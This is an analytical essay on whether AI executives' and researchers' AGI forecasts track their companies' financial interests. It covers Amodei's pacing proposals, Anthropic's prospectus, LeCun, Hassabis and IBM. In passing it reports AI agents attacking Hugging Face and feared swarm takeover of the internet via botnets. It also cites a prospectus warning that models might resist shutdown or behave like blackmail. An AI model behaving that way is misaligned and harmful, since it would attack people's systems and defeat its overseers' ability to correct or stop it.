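Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to Taylor in 2019 that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked at nonprofits. Much the same is true in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano both take near-term AGI seriously, and neither runs a company that sells AI models. After METR's report, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario put an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-reinforcing improvement in AI, in 2027. Christiano wrote of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #194*.

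Nonprofits have interests too. An institute that studies dangerous technology becomes more important if people think the danger is close, and its donors may give more, as one reader noted in reply to Alexander. But a nonprofit does not gain from sales, so critics who want to discount its forecasts need an argument other than the one about share prices.

Alexander also objected that Taylor had listed only the pressures towards short timelines. He argued that someone could have listed the pressures towards long ones and reached the opposite conclusion, so her list should not change anybody's mind. He suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. Taylor replied that she could not have written an equally convincing essay for the other side without lying. Another reader disagreed with her about the field, saying that in 2019 many researchers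 associated early dates with hype and thought late ones sounded more scientific.

Some people also formed their views before they had anything to gain. In 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg predicted on his personal blog that AGI would arrive around 2028. The large financial stake he has had since then cannot be the original source of that forecast. The evidence about Amodei is less direct. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. That supports the sincerity of his fears, but he could have held them while thinking AGI was 30 years away.

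The most common reply to the claim that warnings are advertising is that a company that calls its product dangerous invites the government to regulate it. Ordinary advertisers do not ask for a power to take their products off the market, but Amodei did in June 2026, as The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes. He proposed a system like the one that certifies aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model that uses more than a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release.

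President Trump made a similar point against the warnings in September, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The newspaper responded by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. If Stigler is right, a company's request for rules is weak evidence of sincerity until it is clear which rules the company wants and whom they would hurt.

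### What Amodei asked for in September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

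He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compares Amodei's essay with the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and said the industry was gambling with people's lives. Amodei agreed with nearly all of Coxon's diagnosis but did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone. An agreement between American competitors to slow down would also need an antitrust exemption, which only the government could grant.

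### What the proposal would cost Anthropic

A company gives up some control when it lets in outside evaluators. According to Infobae, evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrassed it. The labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they worry about intellectual property, as Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

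Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Someone who cared only about Anthropic's lead would insist on that condition, but even someone who cared only about safety might include it to win support from other companies, so the essay is a poor test of his motives.

Amodei's other positions are better evidence. In the November essay he opposed broad preemption, meaning a federal law that would stop states from writing their own AI rules, and argued that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions went against Anthropic's ordinary commercial interest. Companies normally want one set of rules and as much legal protection as they can get, and a company that has just raised $107 billion is an attractive target for lawsuits.

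Anthropic's lobbying earlier that autumn looked less generous. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #191* that the company had been showing Congress a draft bill, and that the draft had leaked. It was similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. He thought Amodei's eventual explanation was better than the company's first attempts but still found the episode troubling. A draft that a company does not expect the public to read may show its priorities better than an essay does.

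In November, acting alone, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks and promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable models until 14 days after training it. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day rule.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical account by a software engineer, objects that only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models ten days before the listing. But the engineer accepts that the delay was real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement can bring legal penalties. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors.

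The size of the sacrifice is uncertain. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, a delay of six weeks would cost

6 × $1.3 billion × 0.10 ≈ $0.8 billion,

plus whatever a competitor gained in the meantime. On the day that newspapers reported the delay, the shares rose by about 7%, which on a value of $1.5 trillion is roughly $100 billion. An index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Investors at least did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

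All this fits a company that accepts moderate sacrifices for safety but avoids very large ones. It fits less well with the idea that the warnings are only advertising, since a company that was only advertising would have no reason to keep state laws and lawsuits in place.

### What it would cost those behind

A slowdown can help or hurt a company that is behind, depending on which companies it slows. Suppose one lab is six months behind the leader. If a rule halves everybody's pace, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level, so the lead doubles. If the rule halves only the leader's pace, the follower catches up after twelve months.

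Amodei's second step would apply to frontier labs in democratic countries. AI newsletter writer Alberto Romero thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). If he is right, limiting all of these labs would mostly preserve their current ranking. That may partly explain why Altman endorsed the essay so quickly. Musk endorsed it too, although xAI is further behind. But his whole response was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not commit to any specific policy.

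Chinese labs would lose the most from Amodei's proposal, which combined the slowdown with tighter controls on chips and measures against distillation. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that Chinese labs are close to American ones only because of their talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation. If the US closed the loopholes and stopped the distillation, Chinese labs would fall further behind even while American ones slowed down. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to protect an American monopoly.

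The New Indian Express uses a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to analyse the problem. The preprint models a race between a leader and a laggard, and in one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake. According to the newspaper, Amodei's essay assumes this outcome and proposes preventing it by cutting the laggard's chip supply. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. Amodei's plan would need China to share his fear, and Chinese officials are less likely to believe a warning that comes with export controls.

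A limit on self-improvement would also be hard to verify. Amodei compared such a limit with the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. A lab that obeyed the limit would have to trust its competitors, and those furthest behind would be the most tempted to cheat.

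### Google, and the claim that caution starves rivals

Alphabet pays for its AI mainly with advertising profits and could keep going for years without new investors. Some people therefore reverse the argument that AI companies gain from hype. They say that if a cash-rich company persuades investors to be cautious, its rivals run out of money.

In November 2025 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the BBC that there were "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom. In January 2026 Hassabis told the Financial Times that parts of the industry looked like a bubble. He mentioned startups that raised billions before they had a product, and said Google would be fine if the bubble burst.

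That same month, Amodei and Hassabis appeared together at Davos. Amodei stood by his forecast that a model would match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, and he thought AI might be doing most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months. Hassabis gave about even odds of AGI by the end of the decade. Anthropic was then negotiating a funding round at a valuation of about $350 billion, so each man's forecast was roughly what one would expect given his company's finances.

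Amodei and Hassabis also gave reasons for their views, which can be understood without knowing how their labs are funded. Amodei expected AI that writes code and does AI research to speed up the development of the next model. Hassabis replied that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, while answers in the natural sciences have to be tested by experiment. He added that AI had not yet shown it could come up with the right question. Both said they would prefer AI to develop more slowly than Amodei expected.

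The theory that companies express caution about AGI to deprive rivals of funding has several weaknesses. Google is an investor in Anthropic and was among the companies that bought shares privately at the time of the listing. If Hassabis had scared investors away from Anthropic, Google would have lost money on its own holding. Pichai also said that no company, including Alphabet, would be immune if the bubble burst. Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, although Alphabet depends no more on investors than it did in January.

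Discouraging investors a little would not achieve much either. If OpenAI raised $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would give up about 2.3% of the company. If cautious remarks halved its valuation, it would give up about 4.6%, which would annoy its shareholders but would not stop it from training models. To cut off OpenAI's funding, Google would need investors to refuse its shares at almost any price, and a panic like that would probably lower Google's share price too.

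### IBM's arithmetic

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made two claims on a podcast in December 2025. The first was that the industry's planned data centres could not pay for themselves. He estimated that it costs about $80 billion to build and equip one gigawatt of capacity. Companies had announced plans for around 100 gigawatts, so

100 × $80 billion = $8 trillion,

and he reckoned that owners would need about $800 billion of profit a year just to cover the interest. Krishna also put the chance that today's technology would lead to AGI at between 0 and 1%.

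IBM sells software, consulting, mainframes and small models that businesses can run themselves. It does not compete at the frontier, so it benefits if customers decide they don't need the most powerful models. But anyone can check the estimate by its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, that data centre owners would need $800 billion a year in profit to cover the interest on $8 trillion of investment. That assumes they pay 10% a year on the whole sum. At 5% they would need $400 billion. Companies that build data centres out of profits pay no interest, although their shareholders still expect a return. Not all of the announced projects will go ahead, either.

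Anthropic's adjusted operating income was $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026. That is $3.2 billion at an annual rate, or 1/250 of Krishna's $800 billion, so it is too little to refute him. But his calculation has no bearing on when AGI will arrive, because investors can lose money on a technology that works, as many did on railways and fibre-optic networks.

Krishna's estimate of 0 to 1% is different because it depends almost entirely on his judgement. He said that AGI would need a way of combining language models with other forms of knowledge, which is a reasonable opinion but doesn't explain why the chance would be 1% instead of 20%. Because listeners can check so little of his reasoning, IBM's interest is a good reason to give the number very little weight.

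### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that reason at length before answering, including versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The reasoning models sometimes did worse than ordinary ones on easy puzzles but did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, both failed completely, and the reasoning models began to reason less. Giving a model the correct method hardly helped.

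The best-known technical reply came from Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude as a co-author. He later said that he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, so each point needs checking separately:

- Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three people, no solution exists, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve an unsolvable puzzle. This point stands.
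- The longer Hanoi answers did not fit. A stack of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about 10 tokens a move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, while the models could write at most 64,000. But the models started to fail at around eight to ten disks, well below the limit, so this explains only part of the collapse.
- Models did well when Lawsen asked them to write a program that solved the puzzle instead of listing every move. This suggests that they knew the method and had trouble carrying it out by hand.

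Compounding errors, which LeCun cites in his argument against LLMs, are enough to explain the failures at ten disks. The ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, so a model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the list only 36% of the time. A person without pencil and paper would probably do worse. The paper's critics have had more trouble explaining away its finding that instructions hardly helped. However, the paper tested models from early 2025, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since shown that newer systems can handle unfamiliar puzzles much better. The paper also made no forecast about AGI.

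Many people focused on Apple's motives rather than the paper's claims. The paper appeared a few days before the company's annual developer conference, and Apple had recently postponed an AI upgrade to its assistant, Siri. Apple was behind in AI, so it had an obvious reason to welcome a paper arguing that its rivals' models could not really think. But several of the same researchers had published a similar criticism of language models' mathematics in October 2024, before Apple announced the delay. Apple's embarrassment might explain why the paper got so much attention, but it doesn't affect whether the river-crossing puzzle can be solved with six pairs of travellers.

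Apple's interest changed in January 2026, when it agreed to build its future models on Google's Gemini. It now buys a frontier model instead of trying to match one, so it still benefits if people think such models are interchangeable, but not if they think the models don't work.

### *The Duelling Rhetoric at the AI Frontier*

The essay *The Duelling Rhetoric at the AI Frontier* argues that labs that need investors have reason to present AGI as close, while companies that can fund AI from profits have reason to sound cautious, since caution makes it harder for the labs to raise money. The comparison is useful because it applies the same suspicion to both groups. Six statements show how well it predicts what each company's leaders say.

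| Speaker | How the company mainly pays for AI | Statement | Does the comparison predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Investors, and increasingly customers | AI at the level of Nobel laureates by 2026 or 2027 (Jan 2026) | Yes |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Investors | AGI is "not a super useful term" (Aug 2025) | No |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Profits | Even odds of AGI by the end of the decade (Jan 2026) | Yes |
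| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Profits | AGI in two to three years (Oct 2026) | No |
| Arvind Krishna, IBM | Profits | A chance of 0 to 1% that today's technology leads to AGI (Dec 2025) | Yes |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Profits | Superintelligence "is arriving" (Nov 2026) | No |

A different selection would give a different score, so the three hits and three misses are not a success rate. They do show that where a company gets its money is a poor predictor of what its leaders will say. Opposite incentives on the two sides would not mean that the truth lies halfway between them.

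The comparison doesn't hold for Meta because companies with large profits also have to justify their spending to investors. Meta's shareholders could ask for dividends instead of letting Zuckerberg spend the money on data centres, and they are more likely to be patient if they think superintelligence is close. Meta also competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for researchers, many of whom want to work where they expect the breakthrough. IBM has neither problem, since it isn't trying to build the most powerful models, and Krishna can call AGI unlikely without undermining anything his company sells.

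## Testing whether a speaker's belief follows the interest

How a company pays for its AI is a weak predictor of what its leaders will claim about AGI, so a listener who suspects bias has to look at the individual speaker. The listener can check when the speaker first held the belief, whether it changed when the speaker's interest did, how the speaker's company spends its money, what consequences a false statement would have, and how accurate the speaker's earlier forecasts were. Each kind of evidence can mislead, and a speaker may do well on one and badly on another.

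### Did the belief come before the interest?

LeCun now gains if investors doubt LLMs, but he had publicly doubted them for more than five years before AMI Labs raised its first round. For nearly all of that time, he worked for a company that was building them.

| Date | What LeCun said about LLMs | His position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Scaling up language models to get intelligent machines is like building higher-flying aeroplanes to reach the moon | Chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta |
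| June 2022 | Larger LLMs will not be enough, and machines need world models | The same |
| August 2022 | A system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence | The same |
| February 2023 | LLMs are an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI | The same, three weeks before Meta announced its first Llama model |
| February 2024 | LLMs are not a road to AGI | The same, a month after Zuckerberg made AGI a goal |
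| June 2026 | LLMs are "simply not a path" to human-level intelligence | Executive chairman of AMI Labs |

The June 2022 entry comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper LeCun posted five months before ChatGPT came out. It already contains JEPA and planning with a world model, which are the core of AMI Labs' research. The August statement, from an essay he wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning in the magazine Noema, is nearly identical to what he said in November 2026. So the startup can't be the reason he makes even the strongest form of his claim.

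LeCun's criticism of LLMs in February 2023 and February 2024 is the strongest evidence against the charge of bias, because Meta was promoting its own LLMs at the time. The charge would be much stronger if he had first called LLMs a dead end in late 2025, while he was preparing to leave Meta.

LeCun did have an earlier interest of another kind. At VivaTech he said that the world-model project had existed inside Meta's research lab, where staff already called it AMI. According to French Tech Journal, Joëlle Pineau led it until she left in 2025, and both Zuckerberg and Bosworth backed it. A scientist whose colleagues need a budget for a rival method benefits if his employer doubts LLMs, even if he owns no shares in that method. But LeCun's enthusiasm is older still. In a 2016 lecture he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning without human labels as the cake and other kinds of machine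 learning as the icing and the cherry. A critic can nearly always find an interest that predates the belief, since most experts have spent their careers on one approach or another.

The date of a belief also shows only where it came from. In October 2020 LeCun was talking about GPT-3, which could barely do arithmetic, and he says much the same about systems that now write most of Anthropic's code. He may have seen a limit that better models will still run into, or he may have stopped revising his opinion, and the dates fit both explanations.

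### Did the words move when the interest moved?

Comparing Nadella's statements before and after Microsoft's AGI terms changed does not show whether his belief follows the company's interest, because Microsoft gained from a delay in AGI under both the old and new terms. He made his remark about "benchmark hacking" in February 2025, when OpenAI could still declare AGI without an outside panel. On 29 October 2025, the day after the companies announced the panel, he told investors on an earnings call that he did not expect anyone to achieve AGI, as the contract defined it, anytime soon.

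Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sounded different. In November 2025, after the new terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, he announced a "superintelligence team". In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. The AGI clause was still in force, and an expert panel would have found it hard to reject a declaration of AGI if his forecast had come true. If Microsoft had been managing its public statements to protect its position under the clause, it would have been strange to allow that forecast. But the forecast did help Microsoft sell its office assistant and helped Suleyman recruit for the new team.

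The forecast also weakens any comparison based on April 2026, when the clause ended, because Suleyman was already speaking optimistically two months earlier. Optimistic statements by Microsoft executives that summer therefore may not mean that the end of the clause had freed them to speak. The cleaner comparison would be between Nadella's answer on the October call and his answer to the same question after April. If he still said "not soon" with no payments at stake, that would count against the charge that the clause had shaped his view, while a much more optimistic answer would support it. Without such an answer, the change in April is no evidence either way.

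Even a clear change of tone after a contract changes could mislead, because models are improving at the same time. Suppose that between October 2025 and October 2026 an executive moved his date for AGI from 2040 to 2032. If forecasters with no stake moved theirs from 2040 to 2034 over the same year, new evidence probably accounts for six of the eight years, and the interest could account for only the other two. Hassabis's estimate fell by several years in under a year without any matching change in Alphabet's interest. If another executive's company lost an AGI clause in those months and his estimate fell by the same amount, the drop would not be a sign of bias.

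Interests can also overlap. Microsoft was one of six companies that bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private placement in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft therefore now gains from high hopes for two frontier labs. If Nadella begins to speak more warmly about AGI in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the missing clause, the new shares or better models caused the change.

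### Does the spending match the speech?

SiliconANGLE reported in July that Alphabet had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion. It spent about $91 billion in 2025. Meta told investors in January that it would spend between $115 billion and $135 billion, up from about $72 billion. Given this spending, a cautious remark by Pichai or Hassabis can look insincere, as if Alphabet privately expected AGI very soon.

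Much of Alphabet's spending would make sense without AGI, however, because it rents computers to others. Anthropic alone has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Most of Anthropic's cloud contracts run for seven to ten years, so this one may be worth $11 billion to $16 billion a year to Google, or 6% to 8% of what Alphabet plans to spend in 2026. Anthropic's ability to pay depends partly on investors who believe in its future, so the contract still depends somewhat on hopes for AGI.

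Meta has no comparable cloud business, so it must recover its spending through advertising or products that don't exist yet. That makes the spending better evidence that its leaders expect AI to change a great deal, but poor evidence of when they expect that to happen.

A company may also spend heavily on something it considers unlikely. In 2024 Pichai told analysts that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk was higher on the other side. Suppose that $150 billion of Alphabet's plan would pay for itself and that the other $50 billion is purely a bet on AGI. If a rival's AGI would destroy $2 trillion of Alphabet's value, and the extra spending would prevent that loss, the bet is worth making when

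chance of AGI > $50 billion ÷ $2 trillion = 2.5%.

The $2 trillion figure is an assumption, but a board that believed a similar figure could approve the whole $200 billion and still think AGI was probably decades away.

Critics make a similar comparison for Anthropic. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) compares Amodei's call for a slowdown with the $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases that the company disclosed on 10 November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the day before.

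Despite the large total, a company that expected its sales to grow for a few more years and then level off could have signed the same contracts as one that expected AGI. Much of the money is not due until well into the 2030s or 2040s. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the roughly $68 billion it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Spread evenly to 2045, the rest comes to about $46 billion a year, though the payments are probably heavier in the early years and Anthropic has other costs to cover. The contracts are also consistent with Amodei's call for a slowdown, since he wanted labs to improve their models more slowly and Anthropic needs computers to serve the customers it already has.

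In September Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He cited safety, and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. But the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told staff in August that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing. By 5 November Brockman, now the company's president, had answered "I think so" when asked about a listing the following year, as the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reports in *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году* (2026). At most, Altman gave up the chance of listing a few months early. He may well have meant what he said about extinction, but the delay is weak evidence that he did, because OpenAI had already largely planned it.

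A speaker's conduct is evidence against bias when it would be a mistake if their stated belief were false. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model comes closer to meeting that standard than its computing contracts do, because a company that was not worried would have had no reason to wait.

### What would a false statement cost?

Exaggerating in a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, is much riskier than exaggerating in an interview, where an executive risks some embarrassment years later. Under American law, buyers can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Companies get some legal protection for forecasts, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from it. Writing "we believe" doesn't fully protect a company either, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare*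 (2015) that an opinion can mislead if the company doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis.

Securities and Exchange Commission staff also check drafts and may ask a company to substantiate claims about its business, as National Law Review explains in *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and amended it five times before publishing it on 26 October. OpenAI filed its draft confidentially in June, so outsiders can't yet compare Altman's interviews with a prospectus.

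The difference that formal accounts make is clearest in financial figures. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11%. When Anthropic amended its filing in November, it reported an operating loss of $567 million, a margin of about minus 3%. Both figures can be correct, but only a careful reader of the filing would see both.

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it believed AI would rapidly transform every sector of the world economy, more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet had. It was more careful about timing than Amodei has been in his essays. In an amended version, it wrote that it might soon reach its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress" but had not found that any current model exceeded it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement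 threshold*, which relays TechCrunch. Amodei's September essay had given a deadline of a year for AI that could take over the internet. Lawyers generally remove dates, so the company's caution is only slight evidence that Amodei doubts his own dates.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's document for investors, or 28%. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors, about 15%. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that models might resist being shut down or behave in ways resembling blackmail.

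A long list of risks is a poor guide to what a company believes, because naming a danger is easy and makes the company harder to sue if that danger occurs. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, thinks the company played down the danger of AI because it wanted to sound like a normal company. He writes that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem.

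If he is right, the prospectus is evidence against the view that warnings of catastrophe are a way to raise money. Anthropic had a legal reason to list the dangers when offering its shares, and apparently a commercial reason to soften them. It also told investors that a serious accident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation.

Mowshowitz also found in Anthropic's prospectus that its central business plan was "closing the loop", or using its AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if this failed. The company wrote that it would not pace the frontier alone. Yet on 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems were safe and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise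 on AI safety after record IPO*. He gave no threshold or timetable, so almost nothing Anthropic does could clearly break the promise. Where the promise and the prospectus conflict, the prospectus deserves more weight.

#### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is usually more credible than a boast because it can hurt the speaker if people believe it. Anthropic has published at least one apparent example. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research, roughly a sustained doubling of the pace, and in November Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. A company that wanted investors to expect rapid self-improvement might have been tempted to claim that it had.

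But Anthropic also had reasons to stay below the threshold. Crossing it would have increased the pressure for stronger safeguards and alarmed regulators nine days before the company priced its shares. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argues that nobody could confidently say the threshold had not been crossed, since METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times and possibly 3. That figure was for a later internal model, although he considers the two models reasonably close. METR's range was 1.3 to 3, so its estimate can't settle whether the true figure is above 2. Because the finding that the threshold had not been crossed served one of Anthropic's interests and harmed another, it is weaker evidence of candour than it first appears.

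The amended prospectus contains a better example. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always immediately recognised a significant acceleration in its own progress and might fail to do so in future. That undermines the company's assurances about safety, including its finding about Mythos 5.2. A lawyer might still have recommended the admission as protection against lawsuits.

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic wrote of AI that designs its own successors without people, "We are not there yet", and added that this was not inevitable. The company was preparing to list its shares at the time. But the article also warned that the change could come sooner than most institutions were ready for, so it gave investors little bad news.

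#### Bets and shares

One way to test whether a speaker believes a claim is to offer a bet on it. When Gary Marcus wrote that there was no "chance in hell" that Anthropic would meet its financial projections, Mowshowitz offered to bet against anyone who would give matching odds. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could agree to pay $20 if Anthropic succeeds and receive $1 if it fails, and would expect to gain about 79 cents. Accepting such a bet is stronger evidence than refusing it, since people also refuse because they dislike gambling or tying up money for years. Mowshowitz quotes a man called Charles, who had bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would not grow tenfold in 2026. Charles had written the money off and now put his chance of winning at about 30%. Few commentators would have volunteered such a number without a bet.

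Shares are like a bet that the owner can cancel by selling. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's co-founders generally can't sell for up to 365 days after the listing, so they will earn little from a boast that impresses investors for three months, but could earn a great deal from one that holds up for more than a year.

It would count against bias if a speaker repeated his interview claim in full, including its date, in a setting where he could lose money or a lawsuit over it. Anthropic repeated Amodei's claim about the scale of the change but was more guarded about when it would come.

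### How have earlier forecasts turned out?

A reader can check an old forecast without guessing at the speaker's motives, but only if the forecast was specific and its date has passed.

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that when you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. By 2023 OpenAI's models answered such questions correctly. Those models had learned mostly from text written before September 2021, so they probably hadn't just memorised replies to the interview. The mistake was significant because he meant the example to show why text could not be enough.

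LeCun's failed prediction came four years before AMI Labs had investors, when he worked for Facebook's parent company, so commercial bias is an unlikely cause. The error seems to have come from his theory. He did better in March 2024, when Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. LeCun disagreed, and few people would say that AI had reached that level by the end of 2025.

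Two of his other forecasts are still open. In January 2025 he said at Davos that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs of the present kind, at least not as the central part of an AI system. In June 2026 he said at VivaTech that there would be no "country of geniuses" in a data centre the following year, using Amodei's phrase for powerful AI. The second forecast will be hard to score at the end of 2027 unless he and Amodei first agree on what such a system would have to do.

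Amodei's clearest missed forecast came in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. In May 2026, two months after the later deadline, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its own systems, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2026). The forecast was late even at Anthropic, the company best placed to fulfil it, and later still elsewhere. But it was closer than most skeptics would have guessed, since Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

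The percentage also sounds more dramatic than the change in people's work. Anthropic says its engineers now ship about eight times as much code each quarter as they did before 2025. If people write 20% of that, they write

8 × 0.20 = 1.6

times as much as they used to. The real figure may be lower, because Claude's share is above 80% and people may count code differently when they edit what a model wrote. But AI could write most of the code without the engineers writing less of it. Amodei's forecast was about code, and someone who heard it as a forecast about programmers' jobs would have misjudged it.

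People with less to gain have also been wrong, usually in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, made up mostly of experts who do not run AI companies, underestimated how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming competition problems. The experts may have been too slow to believe a trend that industry insiders were watching every day.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three (24 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 37 months). The group chose the measures and did the grading, so a critic might check both. Publishing a result against its own best-known work is still a good sign. The group has since shortened its forecasts again because progress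 sped up in late 2026.

A forecasting record can make skeptics look more accurate than they are. Suppose one person gives AGI a 1% chance each year and another gives it 20%. After three years without AGI, the first has been right each time, but the second would have expected that outcome about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so the record favours the first by less than two to one. Optimists' errors are also easier to see, because an early date soon passes, while "not within 20 years" can't be settled until AGI arrives or 20 years have passed. Opponents also choose which old quotations to circulate. LeCun's prediction about the pushed table is famous partly because it is funny, and he has made hundreds of less quotable ones.

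A company's forecast might be right by luck even if it was made for the wrong reasons, so the direction of a speaker's errors is a more useful test of bias than accuracy. Amodei's predicted dates for code were too early, which is also the direction his company's interest favors, so his record gives some support to the charge of bias. A speaker whose errors fell on both sides, or mostly against the interest, would have a good answer to that charge.

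### Four speakers

The table applies all this to one claim by each speaker. A dash means there is no usable evidence, which is common for people who run private companies and rarely give dates.

| | Yann LeCun: LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence | Arthur Mensch: extreme risks are "still science fiction" | Demis Hassabis: AGI in two to three years | Dario Amodei: AI at the level of Nobel laureates by 2026 or 2027 |
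|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief older than the interest? | Older than AMI Labs by more than five years, but not older than his career in a rival method | — | — | He worked on AI's risks before Anthropic existed, but that leaves his dates unexplained |
| Words moved with the interest? | No | He calls AI software when discussing control and compares it to a weapon when seeking investment | His date moved closer while Alphabet's interest barely changed | Little change as Anthropic came to rely less on investors |
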